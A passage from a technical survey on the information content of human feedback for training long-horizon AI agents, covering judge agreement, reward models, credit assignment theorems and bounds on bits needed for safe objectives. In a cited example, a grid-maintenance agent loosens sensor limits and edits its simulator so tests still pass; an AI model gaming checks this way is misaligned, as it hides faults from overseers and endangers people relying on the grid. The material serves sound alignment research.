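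Agreement between reviewers can be higher or lower than their accuracy. If two reviewers both trust the agent's confident closing summary, they will agree about an episode they have both misjudged. Reviewers who each pass 95% of episodes at random will agree 90.5% of the time while supplying no information. People may also disagree because they want different things, even though each reports their own wishes accurately. In that case, the designers haven't settled whose wishes define the target.

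*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares human preferences directly with correctness scores. People preferred the answer with the higher score in 41 of 57 comparisons (72%) and called another 39 comparisons ties. An error rate of 28% would give 0.14 bits per label, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval of 59% to 82% corresponds to a range of 0.02 to 0.32 bits. A language model produced the correctness scores, so some of the errors may be the model's.

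AI judges often agree with people more than people agree with one another. On persuasiveness, the AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while individuals matched one another 56% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains that this doesn't show the AI is the better judge, because averaging several people's judgements removes some of their individual noise, which raises the agreement of anything compared with the average.

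### Random and systematic error

If reviewers' errors are independent, taking the majority of more labels reduces them. When each reviewer has an error rate of 0.3, a majority of 3 is wrong 22% of the time, a majority of 11 about 8%, and a majority of 25 under 2%. More labels don't reduce systematic errors. If one episode in ten contains a fault that the agent's summary hides, and all the reviewers rely on the summary, even a thousand reviewers will misjudge those episodes.

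Most real panels are somewhere in between. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, their votes are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ at 0.21 for ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. This casts doubt on the agreement of over 90% among AI annotators in *TaP* as evidence of accuracy.

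*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine AI judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Ten human labels were worth 4 to 6 independent ones, which is better than the AI panel. This comparison probably overstates the human advantage, because the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators.

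People also share biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, good openings and flattery. A chapter summary from the book's publisher, Manning, gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If so, a lab with a fixed budget gets more from extra human labels than from extra AI labels, because averaging over more labels reduces noise but not bias.

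A known bias loses less information than an unknown one. A reviewer known to be always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. But a bias can be hard to tell from a legitimate preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for AI judges' preference for long answers. On one set of summaries, humans also scored longer ones higher, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. Deciding whether to correct for length therefore requires labels from a source that doesn't share the bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, and used 100 examples in some of their tests.

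### A floor under the error

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that systematic losses in human supervision put a floor under a model's error that no amount of data or computation can remove. The main theorem has three assumptions:

1. All the information about the target that is available in training comes through people.
2. With enough data, training finds a model that does as well as possible by the human signal.
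3. Every such model does worse on the true target than the best possible model, by at least some amount γ greater than zero.

The assumptions imply almost directly that the trained model's error stays at least γ above the minimum, mainly because the third comes close to assuming that conclusion. The theorem shows how a flaw in the feedback carries over to the model, but not how large the flaw is in any real case.

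By the data processing inequality, the trained model can't contain more information about the target than the human signal does. Rate–distortion theory gives the least information needed to keep the average error below a chosen level. If the signal carries less than that, the error has to be higher. For example, if many unrelated yes-or-no questions each have one label that is wrong 20% of the time, the labels supply 1 − H(0.2), or 0.28 bits per question, where H is the binary entropy. Getting all but a fraction D of the answers right takes at least 1 − H(D) bits per question, so D can't go below 0.2.

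A second and third label for each question would lower that floor, so it isn't permanent. Rodriguez Dominguez divides the permanent floor into annotation noise, distorted preferences and "semantic compression", where different truths get the same label. Including noise seems too pessimistic, because if errors are purely random and occur less than half the time, the more frequent label is right and a learner with unlimited data will find it. Adding more labels doesn't remove distortion or compression.

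The paper also shows that the floor can be lowered by adding a signal that carries information about the target beyond what people supplied, such as the result of running a program or looking something up. If the added signal resolves everything the human signal left uncertain, the floor disappears. In long agent episodes, running programs can determine whether the code works, but seldom what the designers want. In a test on pairs of right and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, a reward model trained on human preferences picked the right solution 69.6% of the time. Giving half the weight to a check against the answer key raised this to 98.3%. This illustrates the theorem but hardly tests it, because the added signal was the answer itself. The experiments on real preference data are weaker, with accuracies for the main models between 40% and 47%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

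### Many scores from a few labels

A reward model multiplies labels by generalising from them. In the usual method, it gives each response a number r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. An AI judge works from written instructions instead of fitted choices, or from both.

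Write T for the target, L for the human labels, K for what the judge already knew and Z for all the scores it ever gives. If the judge learns nothing else about the target, the data processing inequality gives

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; K) + I(T; L | K).

If a lab collects 10,000 comparisons with an error rate of 0.2, the second term is at most about 2,800 bits, however many episodes the judge scores. Training a second judge on those scores leaves the total unchanged.

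The first term can be much larger if the judge starts as a language model. Its training data includes many complaints about lost files, for instance, so it may need only a few labels to establish which common wishes apply. But it also has the errors that models share. And if the agent was built from the same pretrained model, the judge may add little information the agent lacks, like the coach in Ye and colleagues' experiments. A judge that runs the code or reads the company's rules makes new observations, which the inequality above doesn't cover.

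Human labels can also be used to calibrate an AI judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the judge's verdicts as noisy labels, uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers, and corrects the results on a large set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that such a correction can give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, especially if the judge is accurate. However, Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, as when a lab evaluates its strongest model, no correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

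### Choosing what to ask

Since the number of labels is limited, it helps to ask questions whose answers aren't already predictable. But if an answer is unpredictable only because the two responses are equally good, it carries no information about what people want. When there are several theories of people's wishes, the information an answer carries about which is right equals the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives response A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other gives it 10%, the answer carries 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, or both give 90%, it carries none.

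Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used this idea to train a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. For each of up to 200,000 prompts, the model generated 16 responses. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response would win each pairing, and the algorithm requested feedback on the pair for which their predictions varied most. One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

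With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The result is consistent with the one-bit ceiling and suggests that the ordinary labels were far below it. If equal performance reflects equal useful information, the 200,000 labels supplied at most 20,000 useful bits, or a tenth of a bit each. Choosing better questions explains only part of the tenfold gain, because the method also updated both models continually as choices arrived, with a small change to the training rule to keep this stable. The team projects a thousandfold gain at a million labels, but that extrapolates well beyond the data.

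The experiment simulated all human answers with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same reward model also judged the results. The simulated reviewer makes random errors, but its preferences are stable, and neither fatigue nor long text makes it miss faults. The gain therefore shows how quickly a model can learn fixed preferences, and learning may be slower with real reviewers.

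Other results are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proves a bound on the number of labels its method needs, and reports that the method learns from fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had almost no advantage over random choice in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while each round of selection and training took 20 times as long. Its method picked prompts on which the model's output was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. When the predicted difference is large, the label is already fairly predictable, which may be why the labels helped so little.

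*RLTHF* (2025) applies the same idea to AI labels. A language model first labels everything, and people then correct the labels that are probably wrong according to a reward model's scores. This should work well for mistakes that stand out in those scores, but badly for mistakes that the language model and the reward model both make.

Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work. The method would need much more compute for agents, because choosing a pair from 16 episodes of a million tokens each means generating 16 million tokens per comparison. Better selection would reduce the number of comparisons, but a person would still have to review two long episodes for each one, which can take hours.

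## Why one verdict says little about early steps

Even a correct verdict on a long episode does not identify the steps that caused the result, and the usual training algorithms do little to identify them. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) describes how these algorithms assign the same score to every token, so the wrong turns in a successful episode also become more likely, as in Karpathy's example.

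Over many episodes, useful steps should appear more often in episodes that pass and harmful steps in episodes that fail, so averages can separate them. But long episodes make the averages noisy. Jang shows that the variance of the update includes a term for every pair of tokens, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the episode's length. Scoring individual steps would reduce the noise, because each token's update could then leave out earlier rewards, which the token cannot have influenced. Such scores are hard to get for language models. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls a single score per episode a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes, and says agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns. An algorithm can also compare individual steps across episodes, but *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement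 Learning* (2026) points out that these finer comparisons give noisier estimates.

A better algorithm could remove some of this noise, but it could not extract more information about an early step than the verdicts contain.

### The signal decay bound

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a lower bound on the number of verdicts needed to tell a good version of a step from a bad one. The theorem covers any process with a single inspection at the end, whether a semiconductor line or a chain of reasoning. The process has H steps (here H is a number, not the entropy function). After each step, a summary state records whatever matters for the rest of the task, such as "on track" or "working from a wrong assumption". The good and bad versions of step t lead to different probabilities, P and Q, over these states. Emadi measures the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

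χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(z) − Q(z))² / Q(z),

which is zero when P and Q are identical. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/χ² samples. Let Δ² be the divergence immediately after step t. If the bad version leaves the agent on track 50% of the time and the good version 66%, Δ² is about 0.1.

The proof has four steps:

1. After step t, the agent behaves in the same way under both versions, so any later difference comes from step t.
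2. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the divergence, where η is less than 1. This is a strong form of the data processing inequality. After the remaining H − t steps, at most η^(H−t) Δ² is left.
3. The verdict depends only on the final state, so by the ordinary inequality it cannot separate the two versions any better than the final state does.
4. Let ε be the chance of mistaking good for bad plus the chance of mistaking bad for good. Keeping it that low takes at least n independent verdicts, where

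n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²).

The number of episodes therefore grows like (1/η)^(H−t). With Δ² = 0.1 and the factor (1 − ε)² left out, the formula gives:

| Steps remaining | Episodes, η = 0.99 | Episodes, η = 0.9 | Episodes, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 29 | 350 |
| 50 | 17 | 1,900 | 560 million |
| 100 | 27 | 380,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 200 | 75 | 14 billion | 10³² |

Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the furthest back that n verdicts can reach:

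H − t ≤ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, this is ln(100,000) / ln(1/0.9), or about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, it is about 32 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only 6.6 steps at η = 0.9.

No test that uses only outcomes can improve on the exponential rate. Emadi shows this with a chain of two states, good and bad, that switches state with probability q at each step. In this chain η = (1 − 2q)², so an η of 0.9 corresponds to a 2.6% chance of switching.

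Verdicts are already weak evidence well short of the horizon. At 110 steps in the example, the best possible test on a million outcomes would identify the right version only about 69% of the time. Each verdict provides roughly 0.0000002 bits of information about the step.

But a step at that distance also has little effect on the verdict. With a divergence of one in a million, the pass rates under the two versions differ by at most 0.05 percentage points. Since the effects keep shrinking with distance, improving every step beyond the horizon by the same amount would change the pass rate by about one point in total. For training an agent to pass, the bound is therefore less serious than it looks in the table. It matters more when designers care about something in an early step that the final test doesn't measure.

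### More attempts at the same task

Labs often sample many attempts at one task, but correlation between attempts limits how much extra ones add, just as it does for extra judges. At a correlation of 0.2, Emadi calculates that 10 attempts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and 500 are equivalent to about 5, the maximum. At η = 0.9, that fivefold gain extends the horizon by only 15 steps. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, lowers the correlation but can also lower η, because later steps then obscure the effects of earlier ones faster.

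Emadi tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Results from attempts at the same problem had a correlation of about 0.49, so 16 attempts gave only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Most of this correlation probably comes from some problems being easier than others, since separately sampled attempts at any one problem are independent. The cap therefore limits what extra attempts can show about a model's behaviour across problems.

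This limit does not apply in the same way to a lab that saves the agent's state just after each of two versions of a doubtful step and restarts from there with fresh randomness. With 10,000 restarts from each state, the lab could measure the difference in pass rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and more restarts would narrow this further. At a million tokens per restart, though, evaluating that one step would take 20 billion tokens.

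### Where to put checkpoints

When an intermediate state is labeled, an earlier step needs to affect only that checkpoint, not the final outcome. With m checkpoints in H steps, the hardest step to evaluate is the one at the start of the longest gap. If η is the same throughout, even spacing is best because it reduces the longest gap to H/(m + 1), rounded up. If η varies, it is best to space checkpoints more closely where the signal fades faster.

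Emadi's formula also shows how many labels a person would have to supply. For a 500-step episode with η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, the minimum for testing the hardest step is:

| Checkpoints per episode | Longest gap | Episodes | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 380,000 | 1.5 million |
| 9 | 50 | 1,900 | 17,000 |
| 49 | 10 | 29 | 1,400 |
| 99 | 5 | 17 | 1,700 |

Using few checkpoints would increase human effort here, because the extra episodes need far more labels in total. The total is lowest with a checkpoint about every ten steps and rises again when checkpoints are closer together. The calculation assumes accurate labels and doesn't address how often people find the faulty step in a long record. Reviewer errors weaken the signal further.

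Step labels also have to be combined into a reward that favors success on the whole task. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right and one error ruins the result, an average episode has 99 correct steps but only a 37% chance of success. A model rewarded for the number of correct steps could score well and still fail. In Emadi's sample of 50 solutions to GSM8K problems, 8 had a wrong answer although an automatic checker rated at least 80% of their steps correct. In 6 of the 8, it rated every step correct. These cases partly reflect the checker's limits, since it checked only whether calculations were consistent and could not detect when a solution set up the problem wrongly.

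Emadi tested the decay only on artificial chains with a known η. In one, with η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes per version, the accuracy of identifying the step fell from 89% one step before the end to chance about 23 steps before the end, slightly short of the predicted 26. Another set matched the decay formula exactly, as expected, because the chains were built to satisfy the assumptions. These tests check the mathematics but do not measure η for a language model, let alone for an agent that edits files for hours.

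### Mistakes that leave a lasting trace

The theorem requires the summary state to contain everything from the past that affects later steps. One can always meet this requirement by adding to the summary, up to the complete transcript. But if the summary is the complete transcript, η is 1 and nothing decays, because two transcripts that differ at step 40 still differ at step 500. Emadi replies that credit concerns the meaning of the text, not its wording, and that many texts have the same meaning. The bound therefore needs a summary coarse enough to drop early differences but complete enough to predict what happens next.

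A slightly incomplete summary greatly weakens the bound. Emadi allows for a small mismatch at each step, and gives the example of 0.001 per step over 50 steps. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a 10% chance of error under either version, the exact theorem requires about 1,600 episodes. With that mismatch, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 7, though more may be needed in practice.

Strict contraction is also a strong assumption for agents. Emadi illustrates η = 0.7 with an invented reasoning process whose states are "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". At each step, a fatal error has a 10% chance of returning to "on track" and a 20% chance of becoming minor. The effects of such recoverable errors soon fade, but the effects of deleting the only copy of a database can last for the rest of the episode.

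Suppose a mistake always makes the episode fail, and episodes without it pass half the time. Five episodes with the mistake will all fail, while five without it would all fail only 3% of the time. So a few episodes are enough to expose the mistake, whether 10 or 10,000 steps follow it. With 500 suspect steps instead of one, similar confidence takes about 14 episodes per step. The number of episodes needed depends mainly on how often episodes pass after a good step, because another cause of failure is hard to detect when almost all of them fail anyway. The final test must also check the database to detect the mistake.

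The third assumption is that the learner can tell whether a step was right only from the outcome. Emadi draws this conclusion from a set-up in which the learner sees every step but has no labels for them, so the proof covers tests that use only outcomes. But the steps also contain information about how one state leads to another.

In the two-state chain with η = 0.9, starting in the good state instead of the bad one raises the pass rate 110 steps later by only 0.3 percentage points. Detecting this difference from outcomes alone would take over 100,000 episodes, but a learner that can recognise the two states needs only a handful. It learns from the last step of each episode that ending in the good state means a pass, and from the other steps that the good state usually persists, so it can infer that starting there is better. Many reinforcement learning methods chain short inferences in this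 way.

The hard part for a language agent is recognising which state a long transcript represents. A pretrained model can probably do some of this already, and training on outcomes can improve it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgement of a piece of work, and the models also got better at finding the first error in the work. On agent tasks, two reasoning models improved by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points. Gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, because agents often fail by omitting something, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

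### When outcomes are enough

Other theorems prove that a learner can do well with nothing but outcomes. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a learner that gets one pass-or-fail label per episode. They assumed that the chance of a pass is

1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ(τ))),

where φ(τ) is a list of d known features of the whole episode and w is a list of d unknown weights. They proved that the learner's total shortfall, compared with the best possible behaviour, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes therefore halve the average shortfall.

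This works because the learner needs only d numbers from the verdicts, one weight per feature. If one feature is "deleted a file without asking", the learner can find its weight without working out where in the episode the deletion happened. But someone has to choose the right features beforehand. The guarantee also gets worse as the number of possible states grows, so it is nearly useless if every transcript counts as a separate state. It also weakens when some verdicts are almost certain, because those carry little information.

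Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, do not need such a list of features. They assume that the outcome is the sum of unknown rewards for individual steps, and that the learner has a fixed collection of past episodes. The learner picks, from M candidate reward functions, the one whose totals best fit the observed outcomes, and then uses it to score each step. For n episodes, the error in the predicted value of a new policy (a way for the agent to behave) is at most about

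H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy would meet that combination to how often it occurs in the data.

Episode totals can determine how the parts rank, even though errors in the parts can cancel. Suppose all episodes pass through the same midpoint, with two possible first halves, A and A′, and two possible second halves, B and B′. A wrong reward function could overrate A and underrate B by the same amount and still predict the total for A followed by B. To get all four combinations right, it would have to overrate A and A′ equally and underrate B and B′ by that same amount, so it would still rank A against A′ and B against B′ correctly.

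The amount of data needed depends heavily on whether it must cover individual choices or whole sequences of them. Suppose each episode has 100 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the state is just the step number. Every option then appears in half the episodes, so C is 2, but any particular sequence of 100 choices appears on average once in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) episodes. Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual choices is enough, which makes outcome feedback equivalent to process supervision up to a factor that grows as a power of H, the number of steps. In their bound, going from 10 steps to 500 multiplies the number of episodes needed by 125,000, though the true requirement may be lower.

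### The assumption that separates the two sides

Jia and colleagues assume bounded coverage of state–action pairs, meaning that the coverage coefficient C stays moderate as episodes get longer. Emadi writes that their result does not apply to the processes in *The Critical Horizon*, because C grows exponentially with episode length in those processes.

The near-equivalence can fail when coverage is poor, but the signal decays even when coverage is good. In the two-state chain, the agent spends about half its time in each state, so coverage is good and both theorems hold. The theorems are compatible because Jia and colleagues guarantee only a total reward close to the best. An agent can achieve that while being wrong about early steps that barely affect the total, which are the same steps that outcomes alone cannot identify.

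Jia and colleagues note that if a language model's state is the text so far, the last state contains the entire episode, so covering states becomes as hard as covering whole episodes. C can then grow exponentially. The near-equivalence is useful for a long agent episode only if a compact summary of the transcript exists, the learner can find it, and the data cover it well.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that collect their own data, and to people's choices between two episodes. With good coverage, outcome feedback needs only about H times as many episodes as step rewards. The paper also constructs tasks with d unknown parameters in which outcome feedback needs a number of episodes exponential in d, while step rewards need only about d². These episodes have just two steps, so the difficulty comes from the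 form of the reward function rather than from their length. In another example, an agent that first fits a reward model to outcomes and then explores using only that model can get stuck where new episodes never correct the model's mistakes.

The gap can be large even when it is not exponential. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for process supervision of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps that each add something new. At that rate, process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. This gap is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, which allows for a gap as large as a power of the chain's length.

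### Judging one level at a time

A person who cannot judge a whole episode may still be able to judge parts of it. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people give reliable feedback only on stretches up to a certain length. They split the task between a high-level policy, which chooses a series of goals, and low-level policies, which carry them out. When the task is writing an essay, for example, the high level chooses the arguments and the low level writes each one out. A 1,000-step task could have 40 goals of 25 steps each, so nobody would have to judge more than 40 items at once.

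If people give numerical scores, Yan and Lipton prove that scores on the short low-level stretches are enough. The losses from imperfect low-level policies then add up across the task instead of multiplying. This depends on a large bonus for ending each stretch exactly at its goal, because without it a low-level policy could score well on its own stretch but end at a bad starting point for the next one.

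Comparisons are less informative, because a preference between two versions of the same argument does not show whether that argument belongs in the essay. Yan and Lipton prove that low-level comparisons alone can leave a loss that more data cannot remove, so people sometimes have to compare high-level plans as well. They can judge a plan by how well the agent would carry it out now, which requires tracking its current abilities, or they can imagine perfect execution. The second is easier but biases the feedback. With such feedback, halving the part of the error bound that depends on low-level data takes 16 times as many low-level comparisons, instead of 4.

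The method assumes that somebody knows a good way to divide the task and that the agent can reach every goal with certainty. The final policy can be no better than the chosen goals allow. A goal in this theory also specifies the complete state at the end of a stretch, so nothing else from that stretch can affect the next. Goals for a coding agent usually specify much less. An agent can reach the goal "the module passes its tests" after deleting a backup that it will need 300 steps later, and a reviewer who looks only at the list of goals would not see the deletion.

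## How many bits a safe objective would need

Whether human feedback is scarce depends on how much an agent has to learn from it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a minimum number of bits that a fixed objective needs to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. This minimum can be millions of bits or fewer than ten, depending on quantities nobody has measured for a real agent.

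### Rewards, thresholds and attainability

In this model, an outcome is everything that happens after the agent starts work. For a coding agent, that means all the later prompts, data and logs. The true reward r* scores each outcome between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The designer can't write r* down in full, so the agent gets a proxy reward r̂, such as a count of passed tests or a reward model trained on human judgements. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

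Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can correct this flaw in the proxy once somebody notices it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

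The safety threshold V† lies between two reference values:

- The "contemporary value" is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the preferences. For the power company, it is roughly the value of running the grid as the staff do now, because an agent that acted at random would hardly get a change accepted.
- The "primordial value" is the best average result when a fully capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences.

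Performance below V† counts as catastrophic. The theorem's baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let a be the largest attainability of any outcome. Theorem 1 then states that an agent can reach the threshold on average only if

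I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V†‖b) / a,

where

D(v‖b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities, and it measures how far the threshold is above the baseline. For V† = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the objective needs at least 2.33 million bits about the designer's preferences.

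| Baseline b | Bits if a = 1 | Bits if a = 1/1,000 | Bits if a = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 740 | 740,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2,300 | 2.3 million |
| 0.0001 | 5.6 | 5,600 | 5.6 million |

The number of bits needed depends far more on attainability than on the baseline. Reducing the baseline by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, multiplies the bits needed by only 2.4, while the same reduction in attainability multiplies them by 100.

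A small file of about 290 kilobytes can hold 2.3 million bits, but supplying that much information through human feedback would take at least 8.4 million yes-or-no labels if 20% of them were wrong. Each label would carry at most 0.28 bits.

### Why the bits multiply

A toy case in the paper explains both factors. Every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), and 1 in 100 is safe. Most policies nevertheless lead to safe outcomes, so an agent that picks a policy at random usually does no harm. Now sort the outcomes at random into a million lists. Only the outcomes on one list are attainable, and the designer doesn't know which list it will be. The argument then has four steps:

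1. The agent finds out which list is attainable and picks the outcome on it that the proxy scores highest. The proxy therefore has to determine a top choice for every list.
2. If the proxy contained no information about safety, each top choice would be safe 1% of the time.
3. Raising this to 50% for one list takes at least D(0.5‖0.01), or 2.33 bits.
4. What is safe on one list reveals nothing about the others, so the requirements add up to 2.33 million bits. Doing better on some lists and worse on others can't reduce the total, because D is convex.

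When 1 in 100 outcomes is safe, picking one that is certainly safe takes 6.64 bits. Only half the choices have to be safe, so the average falls to 3.32 bits per list. The designer needs about one bit less per list because it doesn't matter which half are safe, which gives the figure of 2.33.

So the KL factor is the number of bits for one choice, and 1/a is the number of choices to prepare. Marklund and colleagues compare 1/a to a contingency plan in which the designer has to name a safe outcome, then another in case the first is unattainable, and so on.

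### The assumptions behind the bound

According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. That claim is broader than the theorem, which holds only under several strong conditions.

The theorem applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes. It does not apply to rules about actions, such as "ask before deleting files", or to training an agent to imitate people. One rule about actions may cover millions of outcomes, which is an argument for judging individual steps as well as results. The paper studies outcomes because people want very capable agents to do things that nobody knows how to do, such as curing a disease, and a designer can reward a cure without knowing the steps.

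The objective must also be fixed before the agent learns about its environment. This excludes a penalty for departing from what would have happened without the agent, because what would have happened depends on the environment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that much safety work also treats objectives as fixed once specified.

The theorem also assumes that preferences are independent of the set of results an agent can bring about. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) give reasons to doubt this. They point out that the state of the world already contains information about what people want, because people have long arranged it to suit themselves and evolved to need the oxygen that was there. If this makes good outcomes more common among the attainable ones, an objective needs fewer bits than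 the theorem requires.

The later paper also calls a definition of catastrophe based on an unrelated goal, like the one in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, "problematic", because its validity depends on what an agent with such a goal would achieve. The replacement definition compares the value an agent achieves with that of a very simple course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, this change does not affect the average, since all outcomes chosen without regard to preferences have the same expected reward. The objection therefore mainly affects whether real cases should be called catastrophes.

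The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser. Real training usually stops early, and a deployed model with frozen weights may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

Perfectly optimising a flawed objective isn't always harmful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which people with limited resources value the sum of happiness and beauty but maximise only happiness. They end with a total of about 4.25, which is a loss if they started with 3 of each (a total of 6) but a gain if they started with 2 of each (a total of 4). Theorem 1 is about agents that start with a lot to lose.

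### What generalisation can save

The bound depends mainly on the condition that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this condition, knowing the value of a million outcomes would reveal nothing about the next one, so the preferences have no description shorter than a list of every outcome's value. If they did, the bound could not hold. For example, if preferences are a weighted sum of 1,000 known features and 10 bits are enough for each weight, then 10,000 bits describe the preferences completely, and no objective could need more, however low the attainability.

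Theorem 2 relaxes this condition by dividing the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards for different groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the largest attainability of any group, meaning the chance that the agent could bring about at least one outcome in that group.

Grouping outcomes this way can greatly reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose an outcome includes 20 yes-or-no details that the agent can't control, such as which of 20 customers log in on a certain day. Any exact outcome then has an attainability of about one in a million. But if the designer doesn't care about those details, all the variants belong to one group, which the agent may be able to reach with certainty. With the same threshold and baseline, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

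Marklund and colleagues think generalisation is unlikely to help this much. They consider environments without randomness in which all the outcomes in a group are attainable under the same circumstances, so grouping does not change attainability. This assumption is plausible for some differences between outcomes, but not for the 20 customers, because exactly one variant is attainable each time.

However, a large group can contain outcomes with different rewards. "The grid has few outages" is easy to attain, but it includes both a well-run grid and one with disabled sensors. Splitting the group until all outcomes in each part have the same reward may lower attainability again. How many bits a real objective needs depends on whether people's preferences allow groups that are both large and uniform in reward, which the theorem doesn't determine.

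Theorem 2 also leaves out generalisation between groups. A person who learns that disabling a grid's sensors is bad will probably conclude that disabling a hospital's alarms is bad too. In the model, the second fact would take as many new bits as the first.

### Whether pretraining could supply the bits

The theorem includes information about preferences from any source, so human-written text can contribute as much as labels. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's training text carried about 3 × 10¹³ bits, roughly 13 million times the 2.3 million bits in the example, so a tiny fraction of it would be enough.

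Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement for a coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome takes terabytes, and that there are millions or billions of outcomes to specify. Even a million terabytes would be 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, over 250,000 times as much as the text carried. This probably overstates the need, because it uses the length of a complete description, while the KL factor counts only the bits needed to pick a safe outcome. At a threshold of 0.5, that factor reaches a terabyte only if the baseline is about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Much of a complete description also concerns how the world works, which a capable agent already knows.

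Pretraining also weakens the theorem's condition that the proxy contain no information about the environment beyond what the preferences reveal. A reward model that starts as a language model already contains a good deal of information about which outcomes are realistic, so it doesn't have to cover all of them equally. In the toy case, if this information narrowed a million lists to a thousand, about 2,300 bits would be enough.

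But the objective has to contain the bits, and a model can know what people want without pursuing it. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that training on external behaviour specifies goals very imprecisely, because behaviour leaves many details of the goal open. If so, pretraining could supply all the necessary knowledge and training could still fail to make the agent act on it. Human text also covers familiar situations best, while the outcomes in the power-grid example are dangerous partly because nobody thought of them.

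Pointing an agent towards knowledge it already has would take few bits, if there were a reliable way to do it. For instance, choosing the right one of a million candidate objectives takes only 20 bits. This is perhaps the best reason to think human feedback can be enough, but it holds only if one of the candidates is safe and reviewers can tell it from the others.

### Getting useful results from few bits

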